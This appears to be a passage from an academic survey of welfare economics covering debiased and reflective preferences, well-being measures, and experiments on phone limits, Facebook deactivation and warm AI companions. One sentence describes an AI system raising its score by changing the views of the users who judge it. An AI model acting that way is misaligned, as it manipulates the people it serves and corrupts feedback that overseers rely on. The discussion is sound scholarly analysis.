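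Because each person chose both before and after reading the information, the experiment could measure how much each person's valuation changed. A simpler experiment would have compared the effect of information on sales with the effect of a price cut. Near equal prices, this comparison would have put the internality at only $0.94, but the people whose initial valuations were in that range raised them by $2.11 on average. The two methods can disagree because the people who switch after getting information may not be the ones who would switch for a price cut.

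Allcott and Taubinsky also ran an experiment in the stores of a large home improvement retailer. Information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought there. This may be because shoppers in the control group had other sources of information, or because the store was too distracting. If the mistake were smaller, the case for a ban would be even weaker, and a $3 subsidy would be too large.

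They call the pure nudge assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. A screen about electricity costs might lead people to give those costs too much weight, or to answer as they think the experimenters want. As a check, some participants also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of participants who read only the favorable information, which makes it less likely that one-sided emphasis explains the result.

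### The phone experiment

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for their apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit as soon as they reached it. Over 12 weeks, this group used the six apps for 22 minutes (16 percent) less per day than the control group. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

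The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

These results give a rough estimate of the internality. If $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes, and use responds in proportion to price, then a reduction of 22 minutes corresponds to about $1 an hour. An hour on the apps therefore seems worth about $1 more in the moment than it did in advance. By the advance valuation, the loss on the 22 extra minutes rises from zero to $1 an hour, averaging 50 cents an hour, or about 18 cents a day. That is nearly $4 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. This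 calculation leaves out habit formation, in which using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues include this effect in their full model and estimate that removing self-control problems altogether would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent.

They urge caution about this figure because the participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, the surveys guided them through setting limits, and the model's assumptions about demand may be wrong. More than half of the time saved by limits on the six apps went to other apps on the phone. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) restates the result as about one-third of social media use and recommends that policymakers help users act on their own long-run preferences.

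The experiment found signs of more than one kind of error. The control group underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of their recent use, which is a small characterization failure. Participants correctly predicted that cutting back would make them use the apps less later on. But when they learned that a bonus was coming, they cut back in advance by only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who take habits fully into account. Not acting on what they knew looks like an optimization failure.

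The 31 percent estimate, however, is about temptation, which is less clearly an error. A participant may want 22 more minutes tonight than they wanted yesterday, and know all the relevant facts both times. To count the extra minutes as harmful, the researchers have to take yesterday's preference as the standard. Participants' willingness to pay for limits gives this some support, but they stated it in a survey about the coming weeks, while they were not scrolling, so it mainly shows what they wanted in advance.

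### The video example

The method works well for the viewer who loses track of time. The internality is the amount they would pay, if they could see a clock, to watch for 60 minutes instead of 90.

The amount of harm is harder to determine when the viewer weighs pleasure and tiredness differently in each frame. Suppose that each unit of utility in the earlier calculation is worth $1. In the moment, with autoplay off, the viewer values watching 60 minutes 40 cents more than watching 90. In the planning frame, the evening before, the difference is $2. Autoplay does harm in both frames, but the harm is five times as large in the planning frame. In that frame, the viewer also loses $1 by watching 60 minutes instead of 30, but they would lose this even without autoplay.

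To use the planning frame, an economist would need a reason to think it was free of error. Woodford describes a theory by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which people see future outcomes indistinctly, and so give them less weight than they would if they saw them clearly. If this is right, someone planning tomorrow's viewing has no reason to restrict their later self, who will be able to judge the options better. But when the viewer sits down to watch, the next day's tiredness will still be in the future and so will get too little weight. Neither frame would then be free of error.

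Autoplay can also harm someone who makes no mistake. If the effort of stopping is real, a viewer who judges time and tiredness correctly is right to continue once autoplay is on, because watching for 90 minutes brings 4.8 units and stopping at 60 brings only 4.2. Without autoplay, they would have stopped at 60 minutes and had 5.2 units. Autoplay therefore leaves them 0.4 units worse off, a loss that an economist looking only for mistakes would miss.

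### The objection that there is no rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object that removing someone's mistakes may not reveal any preference underneath. They use Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front. One customer, Joe, takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. To make Joe better off by his own judgment, the cafeteria's director has to work out what he would choose without his limitations.

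Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can know both without knowing how much enjoyment is worth giving up for his health. If reasoning can't settle that question, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the display, he makes no error in reasoning by taking it. His choices then depend on the display just as Joe's do, so the director can't use them to decide what to put at the front.

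Infante and colleagues conclude that economists who expect to find a consistent ranking treat people as if each contained an inner rational agent. This agent has complete and consistent preferences, and ordinary psychological processes surround it like a shell and distort what it wants. They argue that psychology gives no support for such an agent.

They make a related point about attempts to correct choices with a formula. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Together, these choices violate expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed estimating how a person distorts probabilities and then removing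 the distortion, for instance so that a doctor could choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. But people who make these choices are told the probabilities and could repeat them correctly, so they don't hold false beliefs about them, even though they choose as if they did.

This also limits what Kőszegi and Rabin can infer from bets, because a bet reveals a person's belief only if the person decides roughly as the theory assumes. Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor reconciling a patient's inconsistent answers for use in a model, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really prefers.

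### Hausman's reply and the rejoinder

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting preferences does not require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) recounts Hausman's example of a person who cares about their health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets every one. According to Hausman, these ordinary facts are enough to say that the person would prefer fruit to cake if they were rational.

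In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered by adding detail to Joe's case. Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. When he looks in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he had to eat fruit. Asking him which mood reflects his true self does not help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

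The rejoinder doesn't refute Hausman's own example. If someone regrets choosing the cake in every setting, including the cafeteria, and never regrets choosing the fruit, it is reasonable to call the cake a mistake. Infante and colleagues show that regret in one setting is weak evidence, and that an analyst has to check whether the person regrets the opposite choice in other settings.

### Consistency without an inner agent

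Beck offers a fuller defense, which treats people as rational if their attitudes fit together, however they came to have them. If someone intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes the choice is up to them, consistency requires them to intend to choose fruit. Their corrected preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes were consistent but otherwise changed as little as possible. This definition doesn't refer to any process inside the person. A friend could help them correct the inconsistency by pointing it out.

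Beck acknowledges two problems. The first is why a hypothetical person's preferences should matter to the real one. He answers that preferences are evidence of what is good for someone, and that consistent preferences are better evidence, even if nobody has them. The second is that there may be several ways to become consistent. The person who eats cake could also become consistent by giving up the intention to stay healthy. Beck suggests choosing among these ways using common knowledge about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people.

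This defense answers the objection that the method needs an inner rational agent. But the objection that correcting mistakes can leave the ranking undetermined still stands, since it is much the same as Beck's second problem. His way of breaking ties may be sensible, but it brings in other people's views about what is good for a person, so the result is no longer purely "as judged by themselves". Joe's case is even harder because he values both health and small pleasures, so he may have no inconsistent attitudes to repair.

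How much this objection matters depends on the application. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a household paying more than it needs to for the same electricity is making a mistake. Much of the light bulb result is similar, because the researchers corrected people's information about costs and let them decide how much they disliked the light. The objection still applies to the part of the effect that came from drawing attention to costs, since there may be no correct amount of attention. It applies most strongly to the phone experiment. A participant setting a limit for tomorrow is like Joe at the mirror, and the same participant wanting to keep scrolling is like Joe in the cafeteria. The experiment measured how much the two preferences differ, but the researchers had to assume which was right.

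## Welfare as what a person endorses on reflection

To work out a debiased preference, an economist needs a list of the mistakes to remove. In the phone experiment, the result depended on counting temptation as a mistake. A reflective preference needs no such list, because the person reviews their own choices and decides which to disown. Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria, can consider both choices and conclude that the cake was a mistake, that the fruit was, or that neither was. He can also disown a choice that involved no false belief.

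Philosophers who defend this standard usually mean what a person would endorse if they reconsidered with more knowledge than anyone has, which nobody can observe. Experimenters can only arrange for people to actually reconsider their choices, and whoever arranges this can influence the result. Most objections to the standard come from one of these two problems.

### Informed desires and desires about desires

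In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and sees which desires survive. Someone who wants to be a lawyer only because their parents admired lawyers might lose the desire on realizing this. If someone else pictures the effects of smoking in full and still wants to smoke, that desire passes the test. Brandt excluded persuasion, rewards, the prestige of an adviser and even evaluative language from the process, so that only information could change the person's desires.

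A fully informed person may not want what an ignorant person needs. Someone who knows a city perfectly, for example, has no desire for a map. Peter Railton dealt with this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton also requires the informed self to reason without error, which his account shares with debiased preference. But the informed Lonnie himself decides how much comfort is worth compared with a quick recovery.

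Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) discusses second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to determine what they do. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. Frankfurt's subject was free will, but the distinction also matters for welfare. Two people might both watch videos for 90 minutes, one wishing they didn't want to continue and the other happy to. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. People have passing whims about what kind of person to be, so second-order desires also need to be examined.

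In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky combined these ideas in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky expected that some of these wishes would contradict each other or be too uncertain to predict. Others might be so far from a person's present views that they would be hard to explain to that person, who would have to trust that the wishes were their own.

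### Showing people that they broke their own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people disown their inconsistent choices. They offered 110 people, mostly students, a set of rules, including transitivity, for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and their pay could depend on the decision. Participants adopted the six standard rules about 85 percent of the time. To catch people who would agree to anything, the researchers also offered the opposites of these rules, which participants adopted about 10 percent of the time.

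Participants then faced 33 lottery choices that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules in them. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed participants each rule they had adopted next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was. The researchers later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only the independence rule and its opposite. Under the independence rule, mixing the same third lottery into two others should not change which of the two a person prefers.

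| Response to a conflict | Lab, standard rules | Lab, opposite rules | Online, independence | Online, opposite of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Other | 3% | 11% | 5% | 6% |

The lab results suggest that people often regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes. The online results are weaker evidence of this, because participants changed their choices to fit a deliberately unappealing rule as often as they did to fit the standard one. Some of them were probably confused or just complying. Online participants with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to follow the independence rule as to drop it, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. This would be odd if people changed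 their choices mainly because of insight.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the lab data one rule at a time. They found robust evidence that people correct their choices for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that a person who picks an option from three should also pick it when choosing between it and one of the other two. They replicated the second result with 451 new participants, though the effect was smaller. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

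### Reconsidering choices about retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked people to reconsider their choices without showing them any rules. They had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same investments in several frames. A student might see a gamble as a two-stage tree in one frame and as a single set of final chances in another. If the student chose differently in the two frames, the researchers put both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students who thought the choices should match could pick either option for both frames, but they could also swap their choices or keep them.

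Among the 237 students who attended two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the possible total. When asked to reconsider choices that were already consistent, students changed only 1.9 percent of them, compared with 46 percent of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers merely because someone had asked.

One kind of inconsistency did not become rarer. Some students made different choices at the same point in a gamble depending on whether they had previously turned down a safe option. Expected utility theory treats this as an error, but the students who kept these choices apparently did not see it as one. Letting people judge for themselves has an advantage here, since an economist working from a list of errors would have overruled these students.

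In 46 percent of their explanations, students who made their choices consistent said they had made a mistake at first. In another 38 percent, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for consistency, because deliberating may have helped students understand their preferences. But people would also give the second explanation if the questions had created a new preference.

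### Paying to restrict oneself

Someone who limits their own future choices seems to be acting on a second-order desire, and economists often take demand for such limits as evidence of a considered wish for self-control. To examine this evidence, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 people contracts that would commit them to a level of gym attendance, with penalties or restrictions and no financial reward. Many accepted contracts to go more often, and they did exercise more.

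However, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. It is hard to see how both could express the same person's considered wish. Demand also had little to do with how time-inconsistent people were or thought they were, and it fell when the researchers made people more aware of their time inconsistency. Some may have realized that they would break the contract and lose money. In a field experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own savings plans and penalties, and 55 percent defaulted and lost money.

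The phone experiment is better evidence of a considered wish, because most participants still had limits after many weeks, even though they could have loosened them with a day's notice. But the gym results suggest that the $4.20 people would give up for those limits may not be a precise measure of that wish.

### Steering the second look

Brandt wanted to keep persuasion out of reflection, but an experimenter has to decide what to show people and how to word it. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants liked the rules partly because nothing reminded them of reasons to break them. In earlier experiments, researchers gave arguments on both sides, and participants often found the case against the independence rule more persuasive. Benjamin and colleagues also acknowledge that they had mistakenly hinted to students that their choices were in error, by telling them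 on screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, gave participants a different kind of second look at their choices. In one problem, both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30. Lottery A also offers a 42 percent chance of €9, and lottery B a 38 percent chance, so A looks plainly better. But the researchers showed participants what each lottery would pay for every number the computer might draw, and for a fifth of the numbers A pays nothing while B pays €30. Someone who wants to avoid the regret of missing that €30 has a reason to choose B. The researchers also left out the absurd opposite rules and let participants revise any choice, whether or not it broke a rule.

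Herweg and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choices and did not endorse the rule in the end. The other 30 percent were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for all four rules except the one that favors lottery A. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never adopted the rules, whom Nielsen and Rehbeck left out, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the way researchers have people reflect seems to affect what those people end up endorsing.

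A defender of the standard can reply that researchers should stage reflection in several ways and keep only the conclusions that hold in all of them. This is sensible, but the standard would then work much like P*, with stagings in place of frames, and would leave many options unranked. Even transitivity might not hold in every staging, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants mostly corrected their violations of it, while Herweg and colleagues' participants more often kept theirs.

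### Whether informed selves would agree

Even full information may not make the staging irrelevant. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that one person may be unable to hold all the relevant knowledge at once. To compare two lives, an informed self must know what each is like to live. But someone who has experienced many ways of life can't also know what it is like to be Amish and never to have known anything else. If the person tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how they experience the later ones. If they forget each life before starting the next, they eventually have to recover all the memories together, which brings back the same difficulty.

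Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that people's responses to information depend on their character and the order in which they learn things. Full information might also change someone so much that the actual person would have no reason to accept the informed self's advice.

The best reply to Sobel's and Rosati's objections is to require the person to have less information. A viewer deciding between 60 and 90 minutes of video needs to know how the time passed and how tired they will be, but doesn't need to know about every possible life. The objections are much stronger against extrapolating what someone would want their whole life to be like, as Yudkowsky's proposal does.

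### Endorsement that the influence produced

An influence can also change the views by which a person later judges it. Suppose a year of autoplay turns someone who valued quiet evenings into someone who finds them dull. This change may lead the person to sincerely approve of autoplay on reflection. An AI system whose objective scores its behavior by users' final views could likewise score higher by changing those views.

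Giving the earlier self a veto would be too strict, because people who learn to love opera may come to approve of something they once would have refused. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether the person would have resisted the process that formed a desire if they had paid attention to it. This test helps when someone would object on learning how a product had shaped their habits, but it helps less when the influence also changed how they feel about being influenced.

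For comparison, researchers could also give the same information to similar people who had never used autoplay. If these people also came to favor long evenings of video, autoplay probably didn't create the users' approval. If they didn't, that approval would be weaker evidence that autoplay had been good for the users, though it might still reflect something they had learned from experience.

### When a changed mind is learning

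Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often people change their minds when no one is trying to influence them. They asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 such decisions in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with some cases repeated. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated cases between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. These were moral judgments about other people, but the same question, whether a changed answer reflects a real change of view or just noise, applies to judgments about one's own interests.

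Participants who gave steadier answers tended to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or become tired and taken shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely distinguish between these explanations, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

A change is more likely to be learning if the person can give a reason for it that they still accept later, when they are rested and nobody is prompting them. The retirement experiment partly tests this. Among students who faced the same sums in both sessions, 72.5 percent of choices matched across sessions before reconsideration and 77.7 percent matched after it. Reflection made their choices somewhat more stable, but more than a fifth of their reconsidered choices still differed after two to four weeks. Becoming consistent within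 a session is therefore weak evidence that someone has found a lasting preference.

### The video example

Suppose the viewer sees all three of their rankings together, with a record of what each evening was like and how tired they were the next day. They preferred 90 minutes to 60 only with autoplay on, when stopping took effort. Few people would give that effort as a reason for wanting the longer session, so the viewer will probably endorse 60 over 90. If they do so whether they are asked when planning, the morning after, or during an evening with autoplay running, autoplay made them worse off by this standard. This holds even if they had watched the clock and known how tired they would be, a case in which Bernheim's account does not rank the two sessions.

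Reflection is less likely to settle whether 30 minutes is better than 60, because that depends on how much tomorrow's tiredness matters compared with tonight's pleasure. The viewer may sincerely give one answer the evening before and another once the videos have started. If the viewer still gives both answers after reconsidering, 30 and 60 minutes remain unranked, but this does not affect the complaint against autoplay.

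## Welfare as how life feels and how people rate it

A viewer who has reconsidered carefully may still want 30 minutes of video when planning the evening and 60 once it has begun. The subjective well-being standard avoids this conflict by comparing how the evenings feel, or how satisfied the viewer is with a life that includes them, instead of what the viewer wants. These two measures can rank the same evenings differently.

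### Adding up moments

Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin gave the first measure its modern form in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Economists usually use "utility" to mean whatever a person's choices seem to maximize. Kahneman and his co-authors were interested in experienced utility, which is how good or bad something is to live through. They start from instant utility, u(t), the quality of a person's feeling at moment t, with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The total for an episode that lasts from 0 to T is

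∫ v(u(t)) dt, integrating from 0 to T.

The function v converts the person's ratings into amounts that an observer can add up. Kahneman and his co-authors prove that the formula follows from three conditions: adding a neutral period to an episode doesn't change its value, improving how a moment feels never makes the episode worse, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole episode better. Comparisons of durations then determine v. If an impartial observer judges one hour at pain level 4 as bad as two hours at level 3, level 4 must count twice as much as level 3.

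People don't always choose the episode with the higher total. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had participants hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. When they had to repeat one trial, about two-thirds chose the longer one. They seem to have remembered mainly the worst moment and the end, and the longer trial ended less badly. A designer could bring people back to a product in the same way, by improving the last few minutes of each visit.

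The formula gives a complete ranking of the video viewer's options. If the units of pleasure and tiredness in the earlier example measure feelings added up over time, the totals for 30, 60 and 90 minutes are 3, 2 and 0. Autoplay, which moves the viewer from 60 minutes to 90, lowers their total by 2 units. The result is the same as in the planning frame because the integral gives every moment equal weight, whenever it comes, so β does not enter the calculation. Someone who accepts this standard can endorse the planner's ranking without arguing that people are wiser the evening before.

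### Rating a whole life

Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. It can differ from how the person feels during the day. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), by Andreas Knabe and colleagues, compared employed and unemployed people in Germany. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives, and they felt worse than the employed when doing the same things. But they did more pleasant things during the hours the employed spent working, and over the whole day they felt about as good as the employed did.

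A year of long evenings spent watching videos could have a similar effect. The viewer might find each evening pleasant enough but be disappointed to have done little else. An analyst who uses subjective well-being has to decide which measure counts, and can't settle this from the reports themselves.

### Why ask, when firms can watch what people do

When a platform tests many designs and keeps the ones that hold people longest, users' choice to stay is poor evidence that those designs are good for them, because the designs were selected for producing that choice. Users' reports of their own well-being are separate evidence. If autoplay increases viewing because people enjoy the extra videos, they should also report feeling better, but if it works by making it tiresome to stop, viewing should rise without that improvement.

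Reports can also help where choices give no information. Dalton and Ghosal's drinker always chooses to drink, but an analyst could ask them how they feel on days when they happen to be sober.

### What happened when people left Facebook and Instagram

The best evidence of this kind about social media comes from experiments that pay people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), a randomly chosen group of users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they spent more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, a loss that an index of feelings leaves out.

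A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks off the platform. Before and after, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

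Leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the study's many other outcomes. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and it is less than a quarter of the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy. The weighted average effect in seven earlier experiments was larger, at 0.11 standard deviations, but those experiments were smaller and less precise.

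Averages may hide larger effects on some people. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirming.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about screens in general, because its effects mostly come from replacing one app with others. Phone data from some participants showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it there. Less than 1 percent of the people invited completed the study, and those who would find it hardest to stay off Facebook or Instagram may have been the least likely to accept.

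### What people charge to leave

People want money to give up Facebook, which is puzzling if it makes them feel slightly worse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured how much American college students would have to be paid to stay off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if everyone else stayed on the app. An economist would normally conclude that the apps benefit their users by these amounts.

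But the researchers then asked students to consider having all participating students at their university, including themselves, leave the platform. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this and Instagram users $6. About 60 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users were willing to pay something. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer didn't exist.

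The explanation is that other people's use makes it worse to be a non-user. Let uᵢ(1, X) be person i's utility from using the app when a share X of other people use it, and uᵢ(0, X) their utility from staying off it. With a free app and zero for a world without it, the two valuations are

value of staying when others stay = uᵢ(1, X) − uᵢ(0, X)

value of the app's existence = uᵢ(1, X)

If being left out is bad enough, people can value having an app while others use it and still be worse off than if it didn't exist. Taking the TikTok averages at face value, users are $24 worse off than in a world without the app. Someone who leaves alone loses another $55, which puts them $79 below that world. In the same experiment with map apps, users placed a large positive value on everyone having them, so the TikTok result doesn't seem to come from the method or from a general dislike of phones.

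The amounts are less certain than the pattern. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. But even among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

However, a trap doesn't explain why people feel better after leaving Facebook on their own. Almost everyone else stayed on Facebook during the deactivation experiments, so participants had all the disadvantages of being left out, yet they reported feeling slightly better. Some of them may have overestimated how much they would miss it. The 2018 experiment supports this, because people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it and kept using it less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate its value to consumers. Other participants may have wanted things that don't show up as good feelings, such as knowing the news.

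### AI companions that people like less and miss more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom that tested whether AI companionship can have this effect.

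Participants talked to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked and claimed to have feelings and experiences, while the coldest was formal. This let the researchers compare different degrees of these traits, as a drug trial compares doses.

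In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Participants never found the warm versions significantly more helpful. Yet those who used them reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

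Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm model instead of a cold one would put one more person in this group. The warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation, though less so as the weeks passed. By the end of the month, they had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. Any effect on emotional health was probably smaller than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

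The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and the researchers set the length of the conversations, so the trial can't show whether people would have used the warm models too much. At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but on average those with warm models were not significantly more likely to do so. Still, the trial shows why the timing of ratings matters. Developers often train models on people's preferences in single conversations, where the warm versions had their greatest advantage.

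### People want more than happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and their co-authors presented people with pairs of options, such as a job with better pay and one that allowed more sleep, and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually agreed, with systematic exceptions. People's expectations about purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after accounting for how happy they expected to be.

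These exceptions can't be errors of prediction, because people chose options that they expected to make them less happy. A defender of the standard could still say that these people were wrong to care about status, but neither reports of feelings nor choices can establish that kind of judgment failure.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, raise a related problem, which is that people have to combine different feelings into one rating when they report how happy they are. Suppose Norman's comfort is 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher numbers are better. If he reports a happiness of 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue. If he reports a satisfaction of 5, he has given fatigue twice the weight of hunger. Norman feels the same in both cases, and the weights differ only because he understands the two words differently. Bernheim and colleagues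 see no reason why either set of weights should define what is good for him.

Their solution is to ask about many feelings and use people's choices to decide how much each one counts. First, people report how each option makes them feel, or would make them feel. A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain which options they choose. The researchers then ask how people feel in a situation someone else imposed on them, and apply the same weights. Reports of guilt can therefore help show whether the person who always splits money fairly would be better off if someone else imposed an unfair division, which that person's choices could never reveal.

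About 2,400 people took part in an online test of the method. In some tasks, participants chose between a more equal division of money, such as $2 each, and a less equal one, such as $4 for themselves and nothing for a partner. In others, a computer chose the division. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, happiness, overall satisfaction and sense of fairness and unfairness.

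Happiness and satisfaction predicted choices well, but not fully. When options were equal in both, people still tended to avoid guilt and unfairness and to choose the option with more financial satisfaction. Correcting for imprecise ratings didn't change this. The two general ratings seem to give more weight to pleasant feelings, and less to unpleasant ones, than people's choices do.

The weights also showed that the act of choosing mattered. A less equal division was worth $1.03 more to participants when the computer chose it than when they did, and a more equal division was worth $0.37 more. An economist who looked only at choices would therefore overestimate how much participants gain when someone else imposes the more equal division.

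The method combines the strengths of both kinds of evidence, but it still depends on the choices used to set the weights. Errors in predicting feelings don't matter much, because the model uses the feelings people expected when they chose. Temptation matters more, because weights estimated from choices made with autoplay on would be large for tonight's pleasure and small for tomorrow's tiredness, and autoplay might come out as an improvement. An analyst therefore has to decide which choices to trust, as with P*. The method also assumes that only feelings matter to people in the end. On this view, someone whose friend secretly betrays them is no worse off if the betrayal never affects how they feel.

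### Whether the averages mean anything

Suppose half the users of an app are happy "often" and half "rarely", while everyone who has left it is happy "sometimes". If a researcher codes "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" as 1, 2 and 3, both groups average 2. But the answers don't show whether the step from "sometimes" to "often" is as large an improvement as the step from "rarely" to "sometimes". If it is larger, the users are happier on average, and if it is smaller, those who left are happier.

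In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang proved that this problem is general. One group is happier on average than another under every possible spacing only if at least as large a share of its members is above any given level of happiness. Researchers can almost never establish this from survey answers, because each answer covers a range of feelings. Bond and Lang reversed several well-known findings by changing the spacing. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, so in principle the objection applies to the deactivation experiments too.

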